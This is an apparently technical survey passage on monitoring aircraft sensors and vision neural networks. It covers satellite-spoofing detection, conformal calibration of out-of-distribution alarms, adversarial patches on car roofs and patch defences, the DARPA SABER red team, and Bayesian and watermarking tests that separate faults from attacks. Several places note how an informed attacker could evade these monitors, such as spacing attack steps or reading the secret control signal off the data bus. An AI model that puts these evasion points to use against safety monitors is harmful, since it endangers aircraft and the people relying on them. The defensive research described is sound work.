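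In their November paper, Park and Yoo search for this curve in the pseudoranges of 16 simulated drones. They also use the Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by motion. The drones need no extra antennas. In straight flight, the method detected a transmitter 5 kilometres away in 13 to 60 per cent of ten-second windows, depending on the positions of the satellites. When the formation turned and the receivers measured Doppler precisely, it detected the attack in every window. An earlier defence based on the distances between drones detected the attack in at most 5 per cent of windows. The threshold allows one false alarm in 512 windows, or about one every 85 minutes if the test runs continuously.

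The method becomes much more sensitive as the group gets wider, because the curve grows with the square of the distance from the centre. For the same transmitter, the difference at the edge of a group of jets spread over one kilometre would be about 25 metres, which would be easy to measure if the jets knew their relative positions to within a metre or two. But formations of jets are usually small. The test works with as few as four aircraft, but a group that small makes it easier for an attacker who knows the method to evade it.

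## Checking cameras, radar and the neural networks that read them

The distances a satellite receiver measures must fit a single position, and the laws of flight predict a motion sensor's readings, but no equation predicts a camera's next image. Even a small colour image of 360 by 200 pixels contains 216,000 numbers, which depend on terrain, weather and light that the aircraft cannot calculate in advance. A monitor therefore has no residual (the difference between predicted and measured values) to test.

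A neural network turns the image into something the aircraft can use, such as a box around a runway. Each box has a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes that score below a limit, often 0.5. The score is a poor monitor of the network's errors. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that it often overstates or understates the true uncertainty and offers no statistical guarantee.

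A network can also misinterpret a good image. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a simulation in which a network used a wing-mounted camera to steer a taxiing aircraft. The network mistook another runway marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. The aircraft stayed on course when the marking was covered in the image. Designers therefore rely on indirect checks: whether the image is usable, whether it resembles the training data, whether other sensors agree with the network, and whether detected objects move as real ones would.

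### Image quality

The simplest checks run before the network processes the image:

- **Dropped or frozen frames:** A gap in the image numbers reveals a lost image, as it does with other messages. Two identical images in a row suggest a frozen camera, because sensor noise makes real images differ slightly.
- **Blur:** The monitor counts edges, where brightness changes sharply between neighbouring pixels. Blur reduces the count.
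- **Glare:** The monitor measures the share of pixels at maximum brightness.
- **Dirt:** Pixels behind a speck on the lens stay dark while the rest of the scene moves past.

The limits can come from the training images. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built such a monitor for a network that finds runways during landing. It measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edge detail and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). The monitor rejects an image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images, such as in the outermost 1 per cent. If each property excludes 1 per cent of ordinary images, the four together exclude up to 4 per cent. At ten images a second, that is up to 1,440 rejected images an hour, so this monitor too should wait for several bad images in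 a row.

Dario and colleagues also check whether the aircraft is in a situation that engineers designed the network for, such as being within 3 nautical miles of the runway and rolled by no more than 10 degrees. Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 images in their training collection met these conditions, and they removed the rest before training. To test the image monitors, they added blur, fog, noise and brightness changes to the test images. The position check cannot detect this damage because the aircraft's position and attitude stay the same. An image-quality check would not have caught the misleading runway marking.

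### How unfamiliar an image is

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which a network was trained. A monitor can measure this with a score. One common choice uses the network's internal layers, which convert an image x into a shorter list of numbers, φ(x). Similar images usually give similar lists, so the score can be the distance to the nearest training image:

s(x) = minᵢ ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖

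Here xᵢ is the i-th training image. A high score can mean that the image is unusual or that the network processed an ordinary image unusually. Dario and colleagues therefore reserve the term "out-of-distribution" for scores calculated from the input alone, and class scores based on the network's internal values separately, as monitors for network errors. The distinction matters to the engineer fixing the problem, because only an unusual image calls for new training data.

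The designer still has to decide how high a score should trigger the alarm. Conformal calibration sets this threshold without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve:

1. Set aside n ordinary images that played no part in training.
2. Calculate their scores and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a permitted false-alarm rate α.
4. Use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, and raise an alarm when a new image scores higher.

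Suppose nine held-out images score 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.3 and 3.1, and the designer permits false alarms on 20 per cent of images. The threshold is the score in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 2.3. An image scoring 2.6 would raise an alarm, and one scoring 2.0 would not.

If a tenth image is as ordinary as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 2.3 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of two in ten. This probability is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected, so the rate for one particular set can be higher or lower.

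A stricter limit on false alarms needs far more calibration images. Nine images cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 10 per cent. For one false alarm in 1,000 flight hours, at ten images a second, the designer would need about 36 million images, or 1,000 hours of representative flight. The real requirement is higher, because consecutive images are nearly identical and add little new information. Dario and colleagues avoided a related problem by keeping all images of a runway in the same part of their data. Their validation set has 1,458 images but only five runways, so it provides little evidence of how scores vary between airports.

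The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping the new image with any calibration image would not change the probabilities. A change of season can break this assumption, and an adversary breaks it deliberately by choosing what the camera will see. If the adversary can find a misleading image that scores 2.2, the monitor in the example will accept it every time. The calibration also limits only false alarms, so even a very large calibration set does not guarantee that the monitor will detect an attack.

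Zouzou and colleagues also use conformal prediction, in their case to add a safety margin around the predicted runway box. The box has to contain the whole runway because a later step calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's corners and becomes unreliable if fewer than three are visible. They measure how far each side of the predicted box missed the true edge in held-out images, then enlarge new boxes accordingly. They divide the permitted error rate by four because any of the four sides can fail. A total of 10 per cent allows 2.5 per cent per side, which requires at least 39 calibration boxes. The method is not limited to images. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) combines it with nearest neighbours to warn test pilots of danger in advance.

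### Smoke, new terrain and camouflage

An out-of-distribution alarm shows that an input is unfamiliar, but not that anyone is interfering with the aircraft. A desert may trigger the alarm if the network was trained on data from farmland, and smoke from a burning building can also trigger it. A camouflage net is a deliberate deception, but the troops using it may be friendly, or they may be hiding from every observer and know nothing about the aircraft's network.

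Bad weather alone can resemble an attack. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that detect cars from above. Adding effects such as snow, rain and fog to the images lowered the average confidence of a network not trained for the site from 0.83 to 0.63, even though nothing had been put on the cars.

Neural networks often interpret unfamiliar images correctly. They can also make errors on inputs that look familiar, and Dario and colleagues list deliberate attacks among these errors. An alarm about an unfamiliar image is therefore a good reason to trust the network less for the moment, but finding the cause requires other evidence.

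### Agreement between sensors

A second sensor can supply some of that evidence. When the neural network reading the camera images reports an aircraft ahead, the monitor converts the position of its bounding box into a direction, allows for the time between the image and the radar scan, and looks for a radar return in that direction. If the radar detects such an aircraft on 90 per cent of scans, one missing return is only weak evidence of a fault. If misses are independent, three in a row would happen by chance only once in 1,000 cases.

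A camera detection without a radar return is weak evidence of a fault, because radar often misses real objects. An aircraft that reflects little radar energy, or one that flies low in front of hills, may be missing from every scan. The designer therefore needs detection rates for different objects, distances and backgrounds. A radar return without a camera detection is even weaker evidence, because cloud may hide the object from the camera. As with two altimeters, the disagreement does not show which sensor is wrong.

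The check is useful against patterns that hide an object from a neural network reading camera images, since paint or print on a car's roof does not stop the metal from reflecting radar waves. An infrared camera may also help, because it measures heat rather than colour. But *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) found that a patch designed for radar images could cause missed and false detections in the networks that interpret them.

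Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a design by Collins Aerospace that uses several sensors to check a taxiing network. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the monitor makes its own estimate from one of three sources:

| Source | How it estimates the distance from the centreline | When the monitor uses it |
|---|---|---|
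| Satellite navigation | Adds up the measured velocity over time | Normally |
| Conventional image processing | Finds the painted line by its edges and pattern | When satellite navigation is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial navigation | Adds up accelerations from the last good estimate | When neither of the others is available |

The monitor can slow or stop the aircraft. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids unnecessary stops on the runway. A further check on whether the images resemble the training data helps determine when the aircraft can resume normal speed. In one demonstration, held at four in the afternoon, the engineers deliberately used a network trained only on morning images. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

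The three sources are not fully independent. The conventional image-processing method also resets the satellite-based position and can supply the starting point for the inertial estimate. If it followed the wrong painted line, the error could spread to both. Because it relies on camera images, it may also fail in the same fog or glare as the network.

### Consistency over time

Geometry predicts how a fixed object's appearance should change from one image to the next, although no equation predicts the next image itself. A runway 45 metres wide spans about 1.3 degrees from 2 kilometres away. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second is 1.3 kilometres away ten seconds later, and the runway should then span about 2 degrees. If the box the network has labelled as the runway has stayed the same size, it probably does not contain that runway.

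Other rules need less geometry. A truck should not become an aircraft in the next image, and an object should not vanish in an open field or move 400 metres in a tenth of a second. These rules take little computing time, but they have to allow for measurement errors, which can be large. Suppose an aircraft 10 metres wide is 10 kilometres away and covers ten pixels. If the box around it shrinks by one pixel, the distance calculated from its size jumps by 1.1 kilometres. To avoid treating this as real motion and raising a false alarm, the monitor has to compare averages over many images or use distances from radar.

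Comparing images over time also helps detect brief errors. A car that disappears for one image and returns in the next was probably there all along. A pattern fixed to the car's roof is harder to detect because it can hide the car in every image. A check for disappearing objects would miss this error, since the car never appears in the first place.

### A monitor for a taxiing aircraft

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022), a study from NASA and Boeing, combines several of these checks. It uses the X-Plane flight simulator and a network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading error. A simple controller steers the aircraft with these two estimates.

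Before the aircraft operates, the design uses a tool called SYSAI to run many simulations and build a statistical model of when the system is safe. SYSAI concentrates on conditions near the boundary between success and failure, where additional tests are most informative. During operation, a monitor called R2U2 checks whether the aircraft follows temporal-logic rules with limits taken from this model. If the aircraft breaks an important rule, a switch replaces the network with a simpler method, such as dead reckoning, or stops the aircraft and alerts a remote operator.

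SYSAI first varied the starting position and heading. Almost no runs succeeded when the aircraft had to stay within 30 feet (9 metres) of the centreline. About half succeeded when the limit was 40 feet, and all succeeded at 50. Starting to the left of the centreline worked much better than starting to the right. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* suggests that a similar asymmetry arose because the camera, on the aircraft's right wing, had a wider view of the runway from the left.

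The time of day mattered just as much. With the 40-foot limit, performance was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Images taken outside those hours were undamaged, but the earlier ones were darker than the training data, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow was in view.

The researchers tested one kind of fault, dirt or an insect on the lens, which they simulated as a black square. In many parts of the image it made little difference. It was dangerous near the horizon and in an area near the front wheel, where the network probably looks for the centreline. The monitor works through the fault in four steps:

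1. A conventional algorithm finds the blocked parts of the image.
2. The monitor compares them with SYSAI's map of dangerous areas and calculates a weighted risk.
3. Rules about time filter out brief obstructions and prevent darkness from counting as dirt.
4. The monitor combines the result with its other checks and decides whether to replace the network.

The map should prevent many false alarms, because a harmless speck in a corner no longer shuts down the network. The number is unknown, because He and colleagues report success rates for taxiing but not the monitor's detection or false-alarm rates. One of their printed rules also needs correcting. According to the text, it should raise an alarm when a heading error above 10 degrees persists for more than 10 seconds, but the formula would raise one immediately for an error of 9 degrees.

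A monitor can also check values inside the network. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes one that checks three internal layers of a taxiing network and aborts after a set number of consecutive failed checks. The paper counts an estimate as wrong if it is off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. The network's average errors were 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees, above both limits, so a monitor for this network would have had to reject a large share of its estimates.

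### Patterns designed to mislead a network

An adversarial pattern is an image computed to make a neural network fail. When printed and attached to an object, it can make the network miss the object or report one that isn't there. The pattern is hard to detect because the camera is working correctly and the pattern is a real part of the scene.

The ARMOR study tested patterns on car roofs against networks that detect cars from above. Its defence changes how the network is trained and does not raise an alarm. The network is first trained on ordinary images of the site. It is then trained on images in which everything except the cars is blacked out and part of each car is covered with random pixels, so that it learns to recognise cars from what remains. Training ends with ordinary images again. Without this last step, the network tends to report cars in the background where there are none.

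The table shows the average confidence for real cars. An uninformed attacker does not know about the defence, while an informed attacker has full access to the network and its training method.

| Test | Training | No pattern | Uninformed attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed street camera | Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Fixed street camera | ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
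| Drone over a car park | Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Drone over a car park | ARMOR | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Printed patterns, street | Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.38 | Not tested |
| Printed patterns, street | ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.75 | Not tested |
| Printed patterns, motion blur | Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Printed patterns, motion blur | ARMOR | 0.65 | 0.59 | Not tested |

ARMOR helped in every attack, but motion blur reduced its confidence to 0.65 even without a pattern, and an aircraft would often encounter such blur. The strongest informed attack on the street-camera network reduced ARMOR's average to 0.48, just under the usual limit of 0.5.

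Wang and colleagues report these averages but not detection rates. If the scores followed a bell curve with the published spread, about 73 per cent of cars would score above the limit with ARMOR under the informed attack in the table, and less than 1 per cent with ordinary training. This is only a rough estimate, because scores between 0 and 1 cannot follow a bell curve exactly.

The results also suggest a simpler remedy: lowering the confidence score required to report a detection. With ordinary training, the informed attack cut confidence to 0.14, but average precision was still 0.95. Average precision measures how well the scores separate real objects from everything else, with a maximum of 1. Most cars evidently still scored higher than the background, so a lower limit would have recovered many of them. But this test used only 63 images from one fixed camera, and over varied terrain a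 lower limit could produce many false detections.

A monitor can instead search for the pattern and remove it from the image. In the aerial tests, a leading method of this kind, PAD, raised confidence against uninformed attackers only to 0.48. In one image, PAD found just one of two patterns, and the network still missed the car whose pattern PAD had covered. Wang and colleagues suspect that construction sites and similar clutter make the patterns look normal from above.

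*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough comparison of such methods, tested 11 defences against 94 kinds of pattern in photographs of people. Across all the networks and attacks, average precision for people was 0.31 without a defence and 0.77 with the best one. PAD came close to the best result but took about 30 seconds per image, far too long for use in flight. In tests with printed patterns, it also mistook people for patterns and removed them from the image, which hid them from the network as an attack would.

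Attackers who knew the defence could defeat several of the methods, though PAD held up relatively well. The defences were also weaker against patterns that looked like natural images, because most had been trained on other kinds. Training on a wider range of patterns raised average precision by 0.15. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) likewise attributes slow progress in detecting patterns to a shortage of suitable datasets. Limited computing power may be an easier problem to solve, because *PatchBlock* (2026) restored most of the lost accuracy on small embedded computers, although not in aerial imagery.

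### SABER

Laboratory results may not predict what happens in combat, where an attacker has to work with uncertain distances, changing light and a moving aircraft. Most earlier demonstrations gave researchers complete control over the data and access to the inner workings of the AI, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). DARPA's *SABER* says that the security risks of military AI in operation "remain largely unknown". To assess them, the American programme SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is building a red team, a group that plays the adversary, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years.

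The programme also covers attacks other than patterns placed in front of a camera. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that an adversary could also exploit the sensors, the data links and the surroundings. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) counts tampering with the software environment a neural network runs in as a valid attack.

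The plan allows four months for preparation and nine for exercises with ground vehicles, followed by similar exercises with drones. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems, and HigherGov (2026) lists the contract as running from February 2026 to January 2028. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. If the planned stages began with the BAE contract, the drone exercises will start in about March 2027.

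## Telling noise and faults from deliberate interference

How an aircraft should respond to a strange reading depends on the cause. If its satellite-navigation receiver has broken, it can switch to the spare. If reception is poor in a valley, it can wait until it leaves the valley. But if somebody is transmitting false satellite signals, the spare receiver will pick them up too, so the aircraft has to distrust every sensor the attacker could affect and perhaps change its route. An aircraft that mistakes an attack for a fault continues to use false data, while the opposite mistake leads it to give up healthy sensors or abandon its mission, which may be what an adversary wants.

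Engineers call the search for an anomaly's cause "threat discrimination". Zhang, Keliris and colleagues, in *Identification of Sensor Replay Attacks and Physical Faults for Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that typical anomaly detectors may locate a problem but cannot identify its type. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), on industrial control systems, makes the same criticism of most methods for detecting attacks on sensors. The criticism also applies to the chi-square test and the CUSUM, because a loose connector can cause the same residual as a spoofer.

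### Four possible causes

An anomaly can come from ordinary noise, an environmental disturbance, a fault or an attack. Four kinds of clue help distinguish these causes.

| Clue | Noise | Environment | Fault | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape over time | Brief and random | Grows and fades with weather or terrain | Jump, frozen value or steady drift | Any shape the attacker can produce |
| Sensors affected | Usually one at a time | All that depend on the same conditions | One unit, or several that share a part | All that the attacker can reach |
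| What the anomaly follows | Nothing | Place, altitude, time of day | The aircraft's own vibration, temperature or manoeuvres | A transmitter's range or the stage of the mission |
| Nearby aircraft | Normal | Same effect in the same area | Normal | Same effect if the signal covers them all |

How an error develops over time is the least reliable clue, because an attacker can make it look like wear. The combination of affected sensors is harder to fake. Moosbrugger, Rozier and Schumann (2017), in *R2U2*, give the example of a small drone whose measured altitude suddenly changes. Its barometer, laser altimeter or satellite receiver may have failed, or somebody may be spoofing the satellite signals. If the barometer and laser altimeter still agree while the satellite signal strength fluctuates, spoofing becomes more likely. If they strongly disagree, a failed sensor is the better explanation.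 Several sensors can also go wrong together by accident, as happened when ice formed in the F-35's landing gear.

The aircraft can look for the source of an anomaly by checking whether it coincides with particular movements or locations. A fault that appears in every hard turn, wherever the aircraft is, suggests a loose part. Interference from a transmitter on the ground should stop when a ridge blocks the signal. Muniraj and Farhood (2017), in *A Framework for Detection of Sensor Attacks on Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, detected satellite-navigation spoofing from the way a small fixed-wing drone reacts to it. When the false position drifts sideways, the autopilot steers to correct an error that does not exist, so the drone's true direction of travel departs from the planned path. In simulated flights along a straight line, the angle between the two stayed within about 5 degrees despite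 turbulence and sensor noise, whatever the wind direction, but grew much larger under spoofing. The drone can calculate this angle from its compass direction, its planned path and the sideways airflow, none of which the spoofer can falsify.

If nearby aircraft report the same problem at the same time, a fault is unlikely, since two aircraft seldom fail the same way together. An error in software they share would be an exception. Matching reports are not enough to tell a solar storm from a jammer, and an adversary may block or forge them because they arrive by radio.

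Mistakes by the aircraft's own operators can also look like attacks. Moosbrugger and colleagues describe a case from 2000 in which a Predator pilot accidentally sent a command that erased the drone's software settings and radio frequencies. The ground station could not regain contact, and the drone crashed, at a cost of $3.7 million. A monitor that treated every dangerous command as hostile would have detected the problem but wrongly attributed it to an attack.

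### How much a clue proves

A clue is strong evidence of an attack if it is common in attacks and rare otherwise. The likelihood ratio measures this strength. It is the probability of the clue in an attack divided by its probability in a harmless anomaly. Bayes' rule then updates the odds:

odds of an attack after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 1 anomaly in 1,000 is hostile, so the starting odds of an attack are 1 to 999. The monitor finds a clue that is 50 times more likely in an attack than in noise or a fault. The odds become 50 to 999, and the probability of an attack is 50 ÷ 1,049, or about 5 per cent. If half of all anomalies were hostile, the same clue would raise the probability to 98 per cent. The table adds a second, independent clue that is 20 times more likely in an attack. All the figures are illustrative.

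| Hostile share of anomalies | Starting odds | After the clue with ratio 50 | After the clue with ratio 20 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 : 999 | 50 : 999, or 5% | 1,000 : 999, or 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 : 1 | 50 : 1, or 98% | 1,000 : 1, or 99.9% |

The low starting share is realistic for peacetime, given that about a quarter of the flights in *UAV-SEAD* contained a harmless anomaly. Near a front line where spoofers transmit every day, a share of one half may be more accurate. A designer can therefore store a map of expected interference and adjust the starting share along the route. The map should never set the share to zero, because no evidence could then raise it and an adversary could choose to attack there.

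The calculation also works with all four causes. The monitor multiplies each cause's starting share by the probability of seeing the clue if that cause were present, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. In the next example, the satellite position has jumped. The first clue is that nearby aircraft have the same problem, and the second is that all the satellite signals are arriving from one direction.

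| Cause | Starting share | Chance that neighbours are affected | Probability after this clue | Chance of a single direction | Probability after both clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Environment | 30% | 30% | 98.7% | 0.1% | 16.6% |
| Fault | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Attack | 0.1% | 50% | 0.5% | 90% | 83.2% |

The neighbours' reports almost rule out noise and faults, but an attack remains very unlikely because environmental disturbances are much more common. The direction of the signals then distinguishes between these two causes, because natural disturbances hardly ever make all the signals come from one place. A monitor can save time by first checking for the clue that best separates the remaining causes.

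### Clues that share a cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the clues are independent once the cause is known. In the first example, suppose the clue with a ratio of 20 occurs in every attack and in 1 in 20 harmless anomalies. If reflections from mountains often produce both clues together, that clue might occur in half of the harmless anomalies that already show the other one. Its ratio would then be only 2, so the odds of an attack would rise to 100 to 999, and the probability would be 9 per cent instead of 50.

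Anomalies on an aircraft often share a cause. Two sensors may use the same power supply, antenna or data bus, and two monitors may analyse the same residual. A loose power connector could disturb four sensors at once, and a monitor that treated the four disturbances as independent evidence would put the probability of an attack close to 1.

An adversary can also corrupt several sensors together. According to Sharifi and colleagues, attacks that coordinate false satellite signals with manipulation of the inertial sensors defeat checks that compare the two. Agreement between the sensors would then be weak evidence that their data is correct. Sharifi and colleagues also report that researchers have trained neural networks on the residuals of several sensors to recognise such coordinated attacks.

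### Rules that feed a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network represents shared causes explicitly. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects and a table of probabilities at each point. If a weak radio link can cause two of the clues, arrows lead from the link to both, and the calculation no longer counts them as separate evidence of an attack.

Moosbrugger and colleagues built such a network into R2U2, the monitor that a later NASA study used to supervise a taxiing aircraft. R2U2 runs on its own FPGA and works in three steps. Filters first smooth the data or measure features such as the frequency of an oscillation. R2U2 then checks the filtered data against temporal-logic rules and marks each rule true, false or, if the answer still depends on future readings, "maybe". Finally, the network uses these answers to calculate the probability of each cause.

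Moosbrugger and colleagues tested the monitor with the flight software of NASA's DragonEye, a drone with a wingspan of 1.1 metres, mostly in simulation. In the first of three attacks, an attacker posing as the operator changed the settings of the flight controls and made the drone's nose swing up and down. Neither the command nor the oscillation is suspicious by itself, because operators change settings for good reasons and turbulence can rock an aircraft. The rule for detecting this attack therefore requires both within 400 seconds, with an oscillation that lasts at least 60 seconds. The researchers intend the oscillation to follow the command, but their printed formula does not require that order, so it would also be true if an operator changed the settings to stop an oscillation that turbulence had started.

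The second attack was an attempt to take over the drone through its radio link. The network calculated two probabilities as the attack progressed:

| Time (s) | What the rules detected | Probability of an attack | Probability that the link is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing unusual | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 110 | Many damaged messages | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| 196 | Many unusual commands | 0.63 | 0.87 |
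| 212 | Dangerous commands | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 256 | Damaged messages no longer counted | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 280 | A flood of navigation commands | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Damaged messages alone suggested a poor link. Once strange commands also arrived, an attack explained the damage better, so the probability of a healthy link rose again. Separate alarms for each symptom could not have made this correction.

At 256 seconds the probability fell to 0.40 although the attack was still in progress, because the rule for damaged messages covers only the previous 100 seconds. A patient attacker could exploit this by leaving long gaps between steps. A longer window would make this harder but would also connect more unrelated events.

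The probabilities also depend heavily on the starting value. The network starts with a 50 per cent probability of an attack, so a result of 0.98 means that the evidence is 49 times more likely during an attack than otherwise. If the starting probability were 1 in 1,000, the same evidence would give a probability of attack below 5 per cent.

In the third attack, spoofed satellite signals slowly drew the drone off course. Four rules compared the satellite position with the inertial one, checking the northward and eastward errors each against a small and a large threshold. The network gave a high probability of spoofing during the attack. However, an error that exceeds the large threshold always exceeds the small one, so the rules provide fewer than four independent clues.

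Moosbrugger and colleagues report one demonstration flight for each attack and no false-alarm rates. They chose most of the probabilities by educated guess and adjusted them by trial and error. Each case took about 10 hours of work on the rules and another 25 to 45 on the experiment, and they call this manual labour a major bottleneck. For a large military aircraft, maintenance records could supply the fault rates, but records of attacks are much scarcer.

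Muniraj and Farhood's network combines three detectors and declares an attack when the probability that a sensor is under attack reaches 0.9. They based most of its probabilities on simulated flights with spoofing and sensor failures. In one scenario, a faulty inertial unit set off one detector but not the other two. The network put the probability of an attack on the two vulnerable sensors at 0.033 and 0.021, so it correctly declared none. In another, a faulty airspeed probe kept one detector from picking up an attack, but the network still put the probability at 0.94.

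The starting probability of an attack was 0.85 for each vulnerable sensor. Raising it to 0.94 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 2.8. If the starting probability for that sensor were 1 in 1,000, the same evidence would raise it to about 0.3 per cent. The scenario shows that the network can allow for a broken sensor, but the 0.94 figure comes mostly from the starting assumption.

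Real weather also affected the detectors' performance. The researchers had tuned the detectors on 2,720 hours of simulated flight. When they applied them to recordings of real flights with artificially added spoofing, they had to more than quadruple one detector's allowance for harmless deviations to remove the false alarms. They expect the method to miss attacks made up of small steps.

### An allowance of errors for each sensor

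A monitor should expect some ordinary faults, such as a satellite receiver losing its signal in a tunnel or a wheel slipping on snow. In *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults*, Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2015) give each sensor an allowance for such errors, and the monitor raises an alarm only when the data cannot fit within it. The allowance covers a normal error of up to ε and no more than e larger errors in any w readings.

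The monitor does not know the true value, so it compares the sensors in pairs:

1. It draws a range of ±ε around each reading. If two ranges do not overlap, at least one of the sensors must be wrong.
2. It counts how often this happens. If sensors i and j conflict more than eᵢ + eⱼ times within the shorter of their two windows, at least one has exceeded its allowance.
3. It looks for the culprit. If an attacker controls at most a sensors, and one sensor has such a conflict with more than a others, that sensor must be the attacked one. Otherwise, all the others would be, which is too many.

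Park and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot that measures its speed with a sensor on each of its left and right wheels and with satellite navigation. From four minutes of driving on grass, asphalt and snow, they set the left wheel sensor's normal error at 0.195 metres per second and allowed 11 larger errors in 50 readings. For satellite navigation, the figures were 0.19 and 9. These two sensors conflict when their speeds differ by more than 0.385 metres per second, the sum of their normal errors. Up to 20 conflicts in 50 readings (11 plus 9) can occur without an attack, so the 21st triggers the alarm. At ten readings a second, detection takes at least 2.1 seconds.

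The researchers then added attacks to recordings of 17 drives. The table shows the share of tests that raised an alarm. The column without an allowance gives results for an older method that treats every reading outside the expected range as an attack.

| Test | No allowance | 10 readings | 50 readings | 200 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.06% | 0.64% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant offset | 62.74% | 99.74% | 100% | 100% |
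| Random error | 4.91% | 36.10% | 93.30% | 100% |
| Readings chosen to avoid conflict | 0% | 0.48% | 0% | 0% |

The allowance improved detection as well as reducing false alarms. Without it, the designer has to make the normal range wide enough for the worst harmless error, and most attacks then fall within that range. But the 17 drives lasted only about 14 minutes in total, so zero false alarms is weak evidence about the rate per flight hour.

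An attacker who knows the other sensors' readings can avoid detection almost completely, as the last row shows. The allowance also lets an attacker falsify up to 20 of every 50 satellite readings by any amount without an alarm if the wheel sensors make no errors. Park and colleagues leave attacks that look like transient faults to future work. They also count a permanent fault as an attack, so their method separates brief faults from lasting problems but does not identify the cause of the lasting ones.

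The right allowance may change during a journey. *Adaptive Transient Fault Model for Sensor Attack Detection* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to systems with several operating modes. A fighter would need this, because sensors that rarely err in cruise may err often in a hard turn.

### Ruling out one explanation at a time

Zhang and colleagues address how to tell an attack from a lasting fault, a question Park and colleagues leave open. They consider one example of each, a replay attack and a bias fault. In a replay attack, an adversary records normal sensor data and later sends it to the controller in place of the live data. In a bias fault, a sensor's reading is wrong by a constant amount.

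Replayed data looks normal because it was recorded during normal operation, but it differs from the true readings in a recognisable pattern. The difference starts from the gap between the machine's recorded and present states, then changes according to the machine's dynamics. In a simple stable system, it might shrink from 8 units to 4, 2 and then 1, whereas a constant bias would stay at 8.

After another monitor raises an alarm, the method runs two estimators side by side. One assumes a replay attack and the other a bias fault, and each fits its assumed pattern to the data as closely as possible. For each estimator, the researchers calculate the largest residual possible if its assumption were true. When a residual exceeds its limit, the method rules out that explanation and reports the other. If neither residual exceeds its limit, as after a false alarm, the method gives no verdict.

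The simulated system had three internal quantities and two sensors. When the researchers replayed old data, the method correctly ruled out a bias fault, and when they added a bias, it correctly ruled out a replay attack. They tested one example of each and left external disturbances to future work, so the result does not show how the method would perform in turbulence.

The logic also depends on a complete list of causes. If a spoofer introduced a steadily growing error, the data would not match the replay pattern, and the monitor could report a sensor fault. An aircraft would need an estimator for every plausible cause and an "unknown" verdict for data that fits none of them.

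### Tests that provoke a response

The methods described so far only observe. A monitor can get stronger evidence by making a change that an attacker cannot predict and checking whether the sensors respond. Watermarking, which Mo and Sinopoli proposed in 2009 to detect replay attacks, adds a small secret signal to the controls.

Suppose the autopilot adds a tiny movement to every elevator command, up or down in a secret random order. Each movement should change the measured pitch rate by 0.02 degrees per second, which is too little to detect in a single reading because the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The monitor therefore subtracts the motion it expects without the secret movements, reverses the sign of the result after each downward movement, and averages 2,500 results, which takes 50 seconds at 50 readings a second. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, averaging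 reduces it to 0.2 ÷ √2,500 = 0.004 degrees per second, one-fifth of the change each movement should cause.

An average near 0.02 shows that the sensor is following the aircraft's present motion. A recording contains a different random sequence, so its average would be near zero. With the limit halfway between these two values, the monitor would give the wrong answer in about 0.6 per cent of tests. Doubling the size of the movements would cut the test time to a quarter, but would make the flight rougher.

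The test detects readings that do not come from the current flight, but not a false offset added to live readings, which still contain the response to the secret movements. A dead sensor would also fail the test, so the monitor has to check separately whether the readings are frozen. An adversary with access to the data bus could read the commands, including the secret movements, and calculate a convincing response.

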